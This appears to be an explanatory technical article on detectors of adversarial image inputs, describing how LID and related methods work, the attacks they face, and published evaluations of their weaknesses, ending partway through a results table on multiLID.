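# Four detectors of adversarial inputs: LID, LiBRe, SPAD and EPS-AD

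## The detection problem and the four detectors

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. The best-known cases are photographs. A neural network that classifies images may label a photograph correctly, then give a wrong label with high confidence after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Researchers have since produced adversarial examples for face recognition, object detection, speech recognition and language processing.

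An adversarial detector filters inputs before they reach a model. It computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. LID, LiBRe, SPAD and EPS-AD are detectors for images that appeared between 2018 and 2023, and each relies on a different idea about what distinguishes an altered image from an unaltered one.

### How attackers make adversarial examples

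Let $f$ be the protected model, $x$ a natural input (one that no attacker has altered) and $y$ its correct label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, write the attacker's problem in what is more or less the standard form:

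$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \,:\, d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between images and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The permitted images form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, and the attacker wants the image in that ball with the highest loss.

The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so at $\epsilon = 4/255$ an attack on an image with values from 0 to 255 can change each value by at most 4. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Budgets also vary between papers. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested its detector at 16/255, while *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 4/255 for most of its attacks,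 so the scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

Researchers have disagreed about why such small changes suffice. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) summarises two of the explanations. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a model is vulnerable if it behaves almost linearly. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the response of a neuron with weights $w$ by $w^{\top}\eta$. Each entry of $\eta$ is tiny, but an image has thousands of them, and the attacker can choose their signs so that the contributions add up. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that the neuron's response to the image itself, $w^{\top}x$, also grows with the number of pixels. On their account, the model's boundary between two classes lies close to the natural images and at a slight tilt to them, so a short step in the right direction crosses it. Several detectors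 rely on a similar picture, in which the altered image lies near the natural ones but off the surface they occupy.

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of the field, give formulas for many of them. These are the ones that matter for the four detectors:

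- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y))$.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step several times at a smaller size and clips the result back into the ball.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is BIM from a random starting point inside the ball, often with several restarts.
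- MIM, the momentum iterative method, carries part of the earlier gradients over into each new step.
- DIM, the diverse inputs method, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Like MIM, it makes the altered image more likely to fool models other than the one the attacker computed it on, a property with the name transferability.
- C&W, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, turns the problem round and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. A confidence setting pushes the image further past the boundary than a bare error requires, and attackers have used high settings to get past detectors.
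- AutoAttack runs four attacks in combination. Three use the model's gradients and the fourth only queries its outputs.

Generative attacks use a generative model to produce the altered image. The model is either a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image-making network is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or fake, or a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. AdvMakeup and AMT-GAN are GAN attacks on face recognition, and Diff-PGD is a diffusion attack on image classifiers. Wang and colleagues observe that gradient-based attacks spread their noise over the whole picture, whereas generative attacks concentrate it in salient areas and fine detail and change the background less. Some generative attacks do not limit their changes to the budget $\epsilon$.

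In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene with an object such as printed glasses, a sticker or a mask. The attacker gives up control over individual pixels but can make the change large and visible, so the formula, which confines the change to a small ball, describes this case poorly. Digital perturbations can also survive in the physical world. Metzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial images still fooled a model after the experimenters printed them and photographed the prints with a phone.

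### What the attacker knows, and what the detector has seen

A detector-unaware attacker knows the protected model but not the detector, while a detector-aware attacker knows both and tries to fool both. Metzen and colleagues called them static and dynamic adversaries, and Aldahdooh and colleagues add an intermediate attacker who knows the type of detector but has to guess the rest. The more common colour names, such as "gray-box", vary in meaning between papers. In the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has the protected model's training data but not its architecture. In the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, a gray-box attacker has full access to the protected model and none to the detector, which is the same as a detector-unaware attacker.

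Detector-aware attacks need only a small change to the formula. Metzen and colleagues replace the loss with a weighted sum,

$$(1-\sigma)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) + \sigma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{det}}(x'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detector's own loss for the answer "adversarial". An image that maximises the sum gets the wrong label from the model and looks innocent to the detector. Setting $\sigma$ to 0 gives back the detector-unaware attack. Metzen and colleagues point out that this attacker needs more than the usual access, since users often see a classifier's predictions while a detector's verdicts normally stay inside the system. That is fair, but secrecy is a thin defence. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner went through ten published detectors with new loss functions of this general kind and broke all ten, as Aldahdooh and colleagues recount. A high score against detector-unaware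 attackers therefore says little about an attacker who has studied the detector.

Some detectors are trained on adversarial examples that the defender generates with a particular attack. Any attack missing from the training set is then unseen, though to varying degrees. PGD is formally unseen to a detector trained on FGSM, yet both take signed gradient steps inside the same ball, and Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack generalised to similar and weaker ones. An image from a GAN is unseen in a much stronger sense.

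### Why detect at all

An alternative to detecting adversarial inputs is to classify them correctly. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run throughout training, and Deng and colleagues note that it typically reduces accuracy on natural inputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues add that the developer must choose the attacks in advance and that the resulting model is weak against new ones. Purification passes every input through a generative model that removes the perturbation before classification. It also removes some of the fine texture of natural images, which again reduces accuracy.

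Detection barely changes the model's answers to natural inputs, except those it wrongly rejects. It also provides information about attacks that a repaired model does not. Metzen and colleagues had in mind semi-autonomous systems such as vehicles, where an alarm could switch off autonomous operation, call for a human and warn that someone may be manipulating the system. Zhang and colleagues mention tracing the source of the compromised inputs.

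A detector aims for less than a robust model does, because it withholds an answer where the robust model would give the correct one. A withheld answer can itself cause problems, for example for a car in traffic. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from working may even achieve this by setting off alarms.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues compute the detection rate only over successful adversarial examples, those that fool the protected model. This is sensible, since an attack can raise the loss as far as the budget allows and still leave the predicted label correct.

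Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so choosing it involves a trade-off. One way to choose is to fix the false-positive rate first. *MDD* (2025), which presents a detector for speaker-recognition systems, does this using only clean recordings. It picks the smallest threshold that keeps the share of these recordings that are flagged within a target. The false-positive rate stays within that target in use only if later natural inputs resemble the recordings used to set the threshold.

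Papers on detection mostly avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random natural one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. If 1% of natural images score above every adversarial image and the other 99% score below every adversarial image, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches no adversarial images at any false-positive rate under 1%.

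Such low rates matter because attacks are rare in most settings. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 natural ones, so about 2% of its 50,900 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

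Experiments seldom show how much less reliable a detector's alarms become when attacks are rare, because they use a far higher proportion of adversarial inputs than most systems would meet. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested on equal numbers of natural, noisy and adversarial images. On that mixture, about 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC does not show the effect either, because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

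One response is to judge inputs in batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a window of recent inputs with a reference set of natural ones. It pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and measures how far apart two random halves tend to fall, which gives a threshold with a known rate of false alarms per window. Earlier tests of this type weakened quickly as the window shrank. In the paper's measurements, one caught about 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images and 59% of batches of 20. USAD does better on small windows and was tested on mixtures with as few as 20% adversarial images. This approach is suited to catching an attacker who sends many adversarial inputs in a burst. If only 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, though, about nine in ten windows of 100 would contain none, and a single altered image among 99 natural ones is much harder to detect. LID, LiBRe, SPAD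 and EPS-AD all judge each image separately.

### The four detectors and their names

Ma and colleagues proposed LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) in 2018. At each layer of the protected network, the detector measures the distances from an input's activations to those of its nearest neighbours among natural images. It uses these distances to estimate how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

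LiBRe (Lightweight Bayesian Refinement, Deng et al., 2021) turns the last few layers of the protected network into a set of slightly different versions. It then measures how much the features, which are the vectors of activations that a layer produces, differ between versions for the same input.

SPAD is a classifier trained on real faces with added artificial noise, and it measures how strongly an image shows the traces of noise it has learned. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the detector without an acronym, and its code repository is named SAPD. The name SPAD comes from the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, which proposes a rival detector and shares three authors with the 2023 paper.

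EPS-AD (spelled EPSAD in the 2024 paper) is Zhang and colleagues' method, and EPS stands for expected perturbation score. Here, a score is the gradient of the log probability density at an image, roughly the direction in which images become more natural. It is unrelated to a suspicion score. EPS-AD adds noise of many strengths to an image, averages the scores that a diffusion model gives for the noisy copies, and measures how far that average is from the averages for natural images.

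The "local" in LID's name can mislead, because the other three detectors are also local, each in a different sense. LID uses the nearest neighbours of a feature vector. In LiBRe, only the last few layers of the network vary. SPAD's classifier responds to small patches of the picture, such as an odd patch of colour near an eye. EPS-AD uses noisy copies that surround the image in pixel space.

The detectors also differ in their practical requirements. LID has to read the protected model's activations, and LiBRe has to fine-tune the model, so neither can protect a system whose internals the defender cannot access. SPAD and EPS-AD work on the image alone. Whether EPS-AD needs attack examples is less clear than for the other three. Its scores come from a diffusion model trained in advance without attack examples, but it compares those scores using a deep kernel, a similarity measure that is itself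 a neural network, and the code of Zhang and colleagues has a separate training step for this comparison.

| Detector | Needs attack examples? | Needs access to the protected model? | Needs a generative model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Yes | Yes, to read its activations | No |
| LiBRe | No, random noise stands in for them | Yes, to fine-tune it | No |
| SPAD | No, artificial noise stands in for them | No | No |
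| EPS-AD | Not for the scores; the kernel has its own training step | No | Yes, a diffusion model |

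## 2018: LID, detection by local dimension

Ma and colleagues proposed LID as an alternative to an earlier measure, kernel density, which Reuben Feinman and colleagues had used for detection in 2017. Kernel density estimates how crowded the natural images are around a new input. The calculation centres a bell-shaped curve on the feature vector of each training image in the class that the network has predicted. It then averages the heights of these curves at the feature vector of the new input:

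$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x_i)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the feature vector of the input, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training images, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of each curve. A low value means that few natural images lie nearby, which is suspicious because adversarial examples tend to fall in regions of low probability.

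LID can distinguish points that density measures cannot, because it depends on how a point's neighbours spread out with distance. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a natural point and an adversarial one each have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, a mean distance of 0.19 to their nearest neighbours, and a kernel density of 0.92 at a bandwidth of 0.2. But their estimated LID differs, at about 1.53 for the natural point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

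### From the volume of a ball to local dimension

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$. Anyone who knows two radii and the two volumes can therefore work out the dimension:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

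For a set of data, probability takes the place of volume. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. Putting $F$ into the formula with two nearly equal radii, $r$ and $(1+\epsilon)r$, gives the growth rate at distance $r$ (here $\epsilon$ is just a small number, not a perturbation budget):

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ln\big(F((1+\epsilon)r)/F(r)\big)}{\ln(1+\epsilon)} = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

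The last step holds because, for small $\epsilon$, the numerator is close to $\epsilon\, r F'(r)/F(r)$ and the denominator is close to $\epsilon$. The local intrinsic dimensionality of $x$ is the limit of $r F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. The definition comes from Michael Houle, a co-author of the 2018 paper.

A simple case shows that the formula does what it should. If the data lie evenly on a surface of $m$ dimensions, then $F(r) = c\,r^m$ at small distances, and

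$$\frac{r \cdot m\,c\,r^{m-1}}{c\,r^m} = m.$$

The constant $c$, which is larger where the data are denser, cancels out, so LID does not measure density. A point in a crowded region can have the same LID as a point in a sparse one. Real data rarely lie evenly on a clean surface, so LID is usually not a whole number.

### Estimating LID from neighbour distances

$F$ is unknown for real images, so the detector has to estimate LID from the distances between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample. These distances lie in the lower tail of the distribution of distances from $x$. Under mild conditions, extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the tails of distributions) implies that this tail approximately follows a power law. Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues used this result in 2015 to derive several estimators, and Ma and colleagues chose the one based on maximum likelihood.

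The derivation is short. Suppose that $F(r) = (r/w)^m$ up to some largest distance $w$. The log-likelihood of the observed distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ is then

$$k \ln m - k \ln w + (m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{w}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $k/m + \sum \ln(r_i/w)$. Setting this to zero, and using the distance to the furthest of the $k$ neighbours as $w$, gives the estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

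If five neighbours lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51, −0.22 and 0. They average −0.65, so the estimate is about 1.5. If the distances are instead 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.36, −0.22, −0.11, −0.05 and 0. They average −0.15, and the estimate rises to about 6.8. A high value means that the neighbours lie near the edge of the neighbourhood and its centre is empty. This is typical of high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

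The example also shows that the estimate is less accurate with small samples. One-dimensional data would produce evenly spaced distances, so the correct answer in the first case is 1. Five neighbours give 1.5, and twenty would give about 1.14. Ma and colleagues accept that the estimator is unstable on samples as small as theirs, but argue that the classifier trained on the estimates more than compensates for this instability.

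### Why an adversarial example should have a higher LID

The argument starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on a curved surface (a manifold) inside the space of all possible images. That space has one dimension for every pixel value, and the surface has far fewer. The LID of a natural image on the surface is the surface's dimension.

An attack can change every pixel value, so it can move the image in any direction, and very few of these directions run along the surface. The altered image $x'$ therefore probably lies off the surface, though still close to it. Some of its neighbours among natural images will lie on the original surface, but Ma and colleagues argue that most will not, since an image surrounded mainly by images of its own kind would be unlikely to fool the network. The neighbours would thus come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions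 than any one surface does, so the estimate for $x'$ would be higher.

Most of this is assumption. Ma and colleagues note that the manifold hypothesis is an idealisation. They take the claim that adversarial examples lie off the surface from earlier work, including that of Goodfellow and of Tanay and Griffin. They infer the mixed neighbourhood from the attack's success rather than measuring it. They also cite a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that the perturbation needed to change a point's nearest-neighbour ranking shrinks towards zero as LID and the sample size grow. This proof concerns how easy it is to attack a point that already has a high LID, so it does not show that attacks raise LID.

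The estimate can rise without a mixed neighbourhood. Suppose the five neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all lie on one straight line through $x$. If $x$ then moves a distance of 1.0 away from the line at a right angle, the distances become 1.02, 1.08, 1.17, 1.28 and 1.41. The neighbours are still on the same line, but none can now be closer than 1.0, so the distances bunch together and the estimate rises from 1.5 to 5.6.

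As this example shows, any input away from the natural images can have a high LID, whether or not an attacker put it there. The estimate also depends strongly on the size of the shift. If $x$ moves only 0.1 from the line, the estimate rises to just 1.6. An adversarial perturbation is normally much smaller than the difference between two photographs, so its effect on LID is likely to be small in pixel space and larger in the deeper layers of the network, where the perturbation has grown enough to change the label.

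### The detector, step by step

To train the detector, the defender needs a set of natural images, the protected network and an attack. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch (a small random sample) of 100 natural images.
2. Attack each image to produce 100 adversarial examples.
3. Add random noise to each natural image to produce 100 noisy ones. The noise has the same magnitude as the adversarial perturbation of that image.
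4. Run all 300 images through the network and record the activations at every layer.
5. At each layer, find the nearest neighbours of each image among the 100 natural ones, by the ordinary Euclidean distance between activations, and compute the LID estimate.
6. Collect the estimates for each image into a vector with one entry per layer.
7. Repeat with further minibatches, then train a logistic regression classifier to separate the vectors of adversarial images from those of natural and noisy images.

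For a new input, the detector computes the same vector of estimates, one per layer, using a minibatch of natural training images. Logistic regression multiplies each estimate by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, which is the suspicion score.

The training data includes the noisy images because a network should tolerate random noise, and a detector that flagged every grainy photograph would be of little use. These images also prevent the classifier from simply learning that any altered image is adversarial.

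Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours by cross-validation, which gave 20 for two of their datasets and 30 for the third. They used minibatches because comparing every input with the whole training set at every layer would be very slow. An additional experiment with minibatches of 1,000 showed that larger minibatches improve detection.

In the published procedure, the reference minibatch for an adversarial image includes the image that the attack started from, which a deployed detector would not have. Ma and colleagues do not report how much difference this makes.

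### The results of 2018

The experiments used three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The protected networks were convolutional, with 5, 12 and 6 layers and accuracies of 99.3%, 84.6% and 92.2% respectively. Ma and colleagues discarded every test image that the network got wrong before any attack. They used 80% of the rest to train the detectors and 20% to test them.

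The LID experiments used five attacks. FGSM (called FGM in the paper) and C&W (called Opt) are in the list of attacks above. Two more are versions of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-b runs for a fixed 50 steps. The fifth attack, JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), changes the two most influential pixels at a time until the label changes.

The baselines for LID were kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. The AUROC scores below are for detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

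| Dataset | Measure | FGSM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Kernel density | 0.781 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.952 |
| MNIST | Bayesian uncertainty | 0.324 | 0.916 | 0.255 | 0.887 | 0.713 |
| MNIST | Both combined | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
| MNIST | LID | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
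| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.816 | 0.973 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both combined | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 0.704 | 0.772 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| SVHN | Bayesian uncertainty | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.871 |
| SVHN | Both combined | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |
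| SVHN | LID | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

LID has the highest score in all fifteen comparisons. Its margins are large for FGSM but not for every attack, although Ma and colleagues describe them as large throughout. LID scores 0.825 against BIM-a on CIFAR-10, and Bayesian uncertainty scores 0.816. Kernel density was already close to perfect against BIM-b on all three datasets.

The advantage came mostly from the network's last layers. Ma and colleagues tested each layer separately, using C&W examples on CIFAR-10. The estimates began to separate adversarial from natural images only in the fully connected layers near the output, and separated them well only at the softmax layer, which produces the class probabilities. This fits the expectation that a small perturbation barely affects LID in pixel space. It also means that the detector relies heavily on an image's position relative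 to the classes in the last few layers, and an attacker can influence that position.

Ma and colleagues then tested the detector on attacks missing from its training set. They trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 and tested on the other four attacks. LID scored 0.823 on BIM-a, 0.916 on BIM-b, 0.899 on JSMA and 0.933 on C&W. These scores are good, but the last three are 0.06 to 0.08 lower than with matched training. Kernel density did somewhat worse, with 0.692 on BIM-a and 0.912 on C&W. Bayesian uncertainty was close to LID on three attacks but scored 0.027 on BIM-b, so it rated nearly every adversarial image as less suspicious than a natural one. After 50 steps, a BIM-b image lies so far inside the wrong class that switching off half the neurons hardly changes the prediction. The test covered one dataset and one direction of transfer, from a simple attack to more complex ones.

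They also carried out a detector-aware attack. It modified C&W to search for an image that stays close to the original, gets a wrong label and has a low LID:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\big(\ell(x') + \ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big)$$

The first loss term targets the wrong label and the second targets the LID estimate at the layer just before the softmax. The constant $\alpha$ balances the size of the perturbation against the two losses, and the attack searched for its best value between 0.001 and 1,000,000. Against a detector that used only this layer, the attack failed on 100% of 1,000 MNIST images, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. It always failed against the full detector. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder, whereas Carlini and Wagner had defeated kernel density detection this way.

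This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A suitable image may exist even though one optimiser failed to find it. LID is also awkward to minimise by following a gradient, because an image's nearest neighbours change abruptly as the image moves. In the test of the full detector, the attack lowered LID at one layer while the detector used LID from all of them, so the attacker was only partly detector-aware.

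Ma and colleagues presented LID as a way to characterise adversarial examples, and the detector only as a proof of concept. They ran the attacks at default settings and left the effect of attack confidence to future work.

### Failures against high-confidence attacks

In the formula for C&W, the confidence setting is the constant $\kappa$. Let $Z_i$ be the network's output for class $i$ before the softmax and $t$ the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attack minimises

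$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

together with the size of the perturbation. At $\kappa = 0$ there is nothing more to gain once class $t$ has the highest output, so the image stops just past the boundary. At $\kappa = 40$ the attack continues until class $t$ leads every other class by 40. Ma and colleagues had used $\kappa = 0$.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that LID misses high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker does not know that a detector exists. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, added high-confidence examples to the detector's training data and found that this did not solve the problem.

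Lu and colleagues used the same networks as Ma and colleagues for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, minibatches of 100 and 20 neighbours. Besides C&W, they ran EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes and so favours altering fewer pixel values. EAD has two versions, which select the final image differently. For each attack and confidence level, they trained a separate detector on examples from that same attack and level, though a real defender would seldom know both. The table gives the detection rates on CIFAR-10.

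| Confidence $\kappa$ | C&W | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, $\ell_1$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 42.9% | 64.7% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 41.5% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |

Eleven of the fifteen rates are below 50%. The one high rate, 89.2%, came from the setting that Ma and colleagues had tested. On MNIST the rates ranged from 31% to 60% and did not fall steadily as confidence increased. Against C&W, the rate dropped to 31% at a confidence of 30 and returned to 49% at 40.

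The corresponding AUROC scores look much better. For C&W on CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 40$, the AUROC is 0.829, while the detection rate is 40.4%. Lu and colleagues do not give the false-positive rate for their detection rates, so part of the shortfall in detection may come from the threshold. The standard training set contains two non-adversarial images for every adversarial one, which biases logistic regression towards classifying images as non-adversarial. But the threshold cannot explain the fall in AUROC from 0.991 at $\kappa = 0$ to 0.829 at $\kappa = 40$.

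A plausible explanation is that natural images of the same class form a cluster near the output of the network. A low-confidence adversarial example would then fall between two clusters, at some distance from both, which would give it a high LID. A high-confidence example would fall inside the cluster of the wrong class, so its neighbours would be natural images of that class and its LID could look ordinary.

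Lu and colleagues next trained detectors on a mixture of all five confidence levels, with five times as many adversarial examples. Every detection rate was below 45% on both datasets. For C&W at $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. At high confidence, the rate hardly changed. Lu and colleagues call the result surprising and offer no explanation. One possible explanation is that low-confidence and high-confidence examples shift the LID estimates in different directions. If so, logistic regression could not suit both, because it has only one weight per layer.

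They also made adversarial examples on different networks and tested them on the protected one. Detection rates dropped further, to between 1% and 23% on CIFAR-10, but many of these images didn't fool the protected network. With C&W at $\kappa = 0$, it still classified 96% of them correctly. The high-confidence EAD examples on MNIST are more worrying. At $\kappa = 40$, the network classified fewer than 2% correctly and the detector caught about 31%, so about two-thirds of the images both fooled the network and passed the detector.

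### False alarms in the 2021 review

In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested LID and seven other detectors against the same attacks and reported both detection rates and false-positive rates. The attackers did not know about the detectors. As in the original paper, LID was trained on the attack it would face. The review used the same three datasets plus Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes.

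| Dataset | Mean detection rate | Mean false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 10.0% | 24.7% |
| SVHN | 58.5% | 10.8% | 20.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.9% | 8.1% | 34.1% |

If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with the CIFAR-10 averages would produce about 670 correct alarms and 99,800 false ones per million inputs, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct.

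LID's results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.2% of PGD examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and flagged only 0.3% of natural images. Against a version of PGD that limits the sum of the changes instead, it caught 48.2% and flagged 24.7% of natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the trained detector flagged nothing for five of the seventeen attacks. Its false-positive rate in those cases is zero, which makes the 8.1% average misleadingly low. Without them, the average is about 11.5%.

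Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the failures to two conditions. Distances between neighbours become less informative when the data have many dimensions, as in Tiny-ImageNet. Very small perturbations also leave the two groups of training examples so similar that the classifier cannot find a clear boundary between them. This overlap may explain both the false alarms and the missed attacks, since a classifier trained on overlapping groups will make both kinds of error.

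LID did better against some attacks that use only the network's outputs. Its mean detection rate for these was 88.8% on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 7.1%, but only 40.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, LID detected BIM and PGD well when the attacker computed the perturbations on the protected network, but it was ineffective when the attacker used a substitute network.

### multiLID: keeping the separate distances

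*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) traced the problem to the averaging step of the estimator. The estimator's variance is approximately the square of the true dimension, divided by the number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours, the typical error is about 22% of the true value, or about 1 for a dimension of 5 and 11 for a dimension of 50. Some natural images already have a high LID, and their estimates are the least reliable and the most likely to be confused with those of adversarial images.

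Averaging also discards information, so the original detector cannot distinguish some neighbourhoods that differ. The distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 give an estimate of about 1.5, and so do the distances 0.05, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, where one neighbour is very close and the other four are far away.

multiLID keeps the individual terms. For each layer it produces a vector with the entries

$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)[i] = -\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

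The first neighbourhood becomes (1.61, 0.92, 0.51, 0.22, 0) and the second (3.00, 0.11, 0.11, 0.05, 0), which a classifier can easily tell apart. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, each image has 260 features instead of 13. Lorenz and colleagues also chose the layers more selectively, taking the last activation layer of each block in their larger networks. They replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn boundaries that no weighted sum can express.

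They tested both versions against FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, C&W and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest step across the nearest class boundary. The protected networks were larger and more modern than those of 2018. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). The original LID did well on CIFAR-10, with AUROC scores between 0.85 and 0.995. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it scored only 0.56 to 0.66 against DeepFool and C&W, the two attacks that make the smallest changes. multiLID scored 1.000 and made no errors on any of the thirty combinations of attack, network and dataset.

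Most of the improvement came from using the separate terms, which keep information that the average discarded. The random forest added only a little, because logistic regression on the same terms already reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 everywhere.

The perfect scores come from small test sets of 400 images, half of them natural. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 natural images could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of natural images in general, which is a high rate if attacks are rare. Lorenz and colleagues state that they do not claim to have solved the problem. They followed the usual practice of evaluating each attack separately with fixed settings, so every detector was tested only on the kind of example it had trained on. They add that the detector's robustness against attackers who disguise their examples remains to be verified.

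Their appendix gives results for cases where the training and test attacks differ. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of the two networks, multiLID with a random forest had average accuracies between 73% and 86%, depending on the training attack. On ImageNet the averages were between 52% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some ImageNet pairs of training and test attacks illustrate the range.

| Training attack | Test attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
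|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | PGD | 1.000 | 99.6% |
| C&W | DeepFool | 1.000 | 86.4% |
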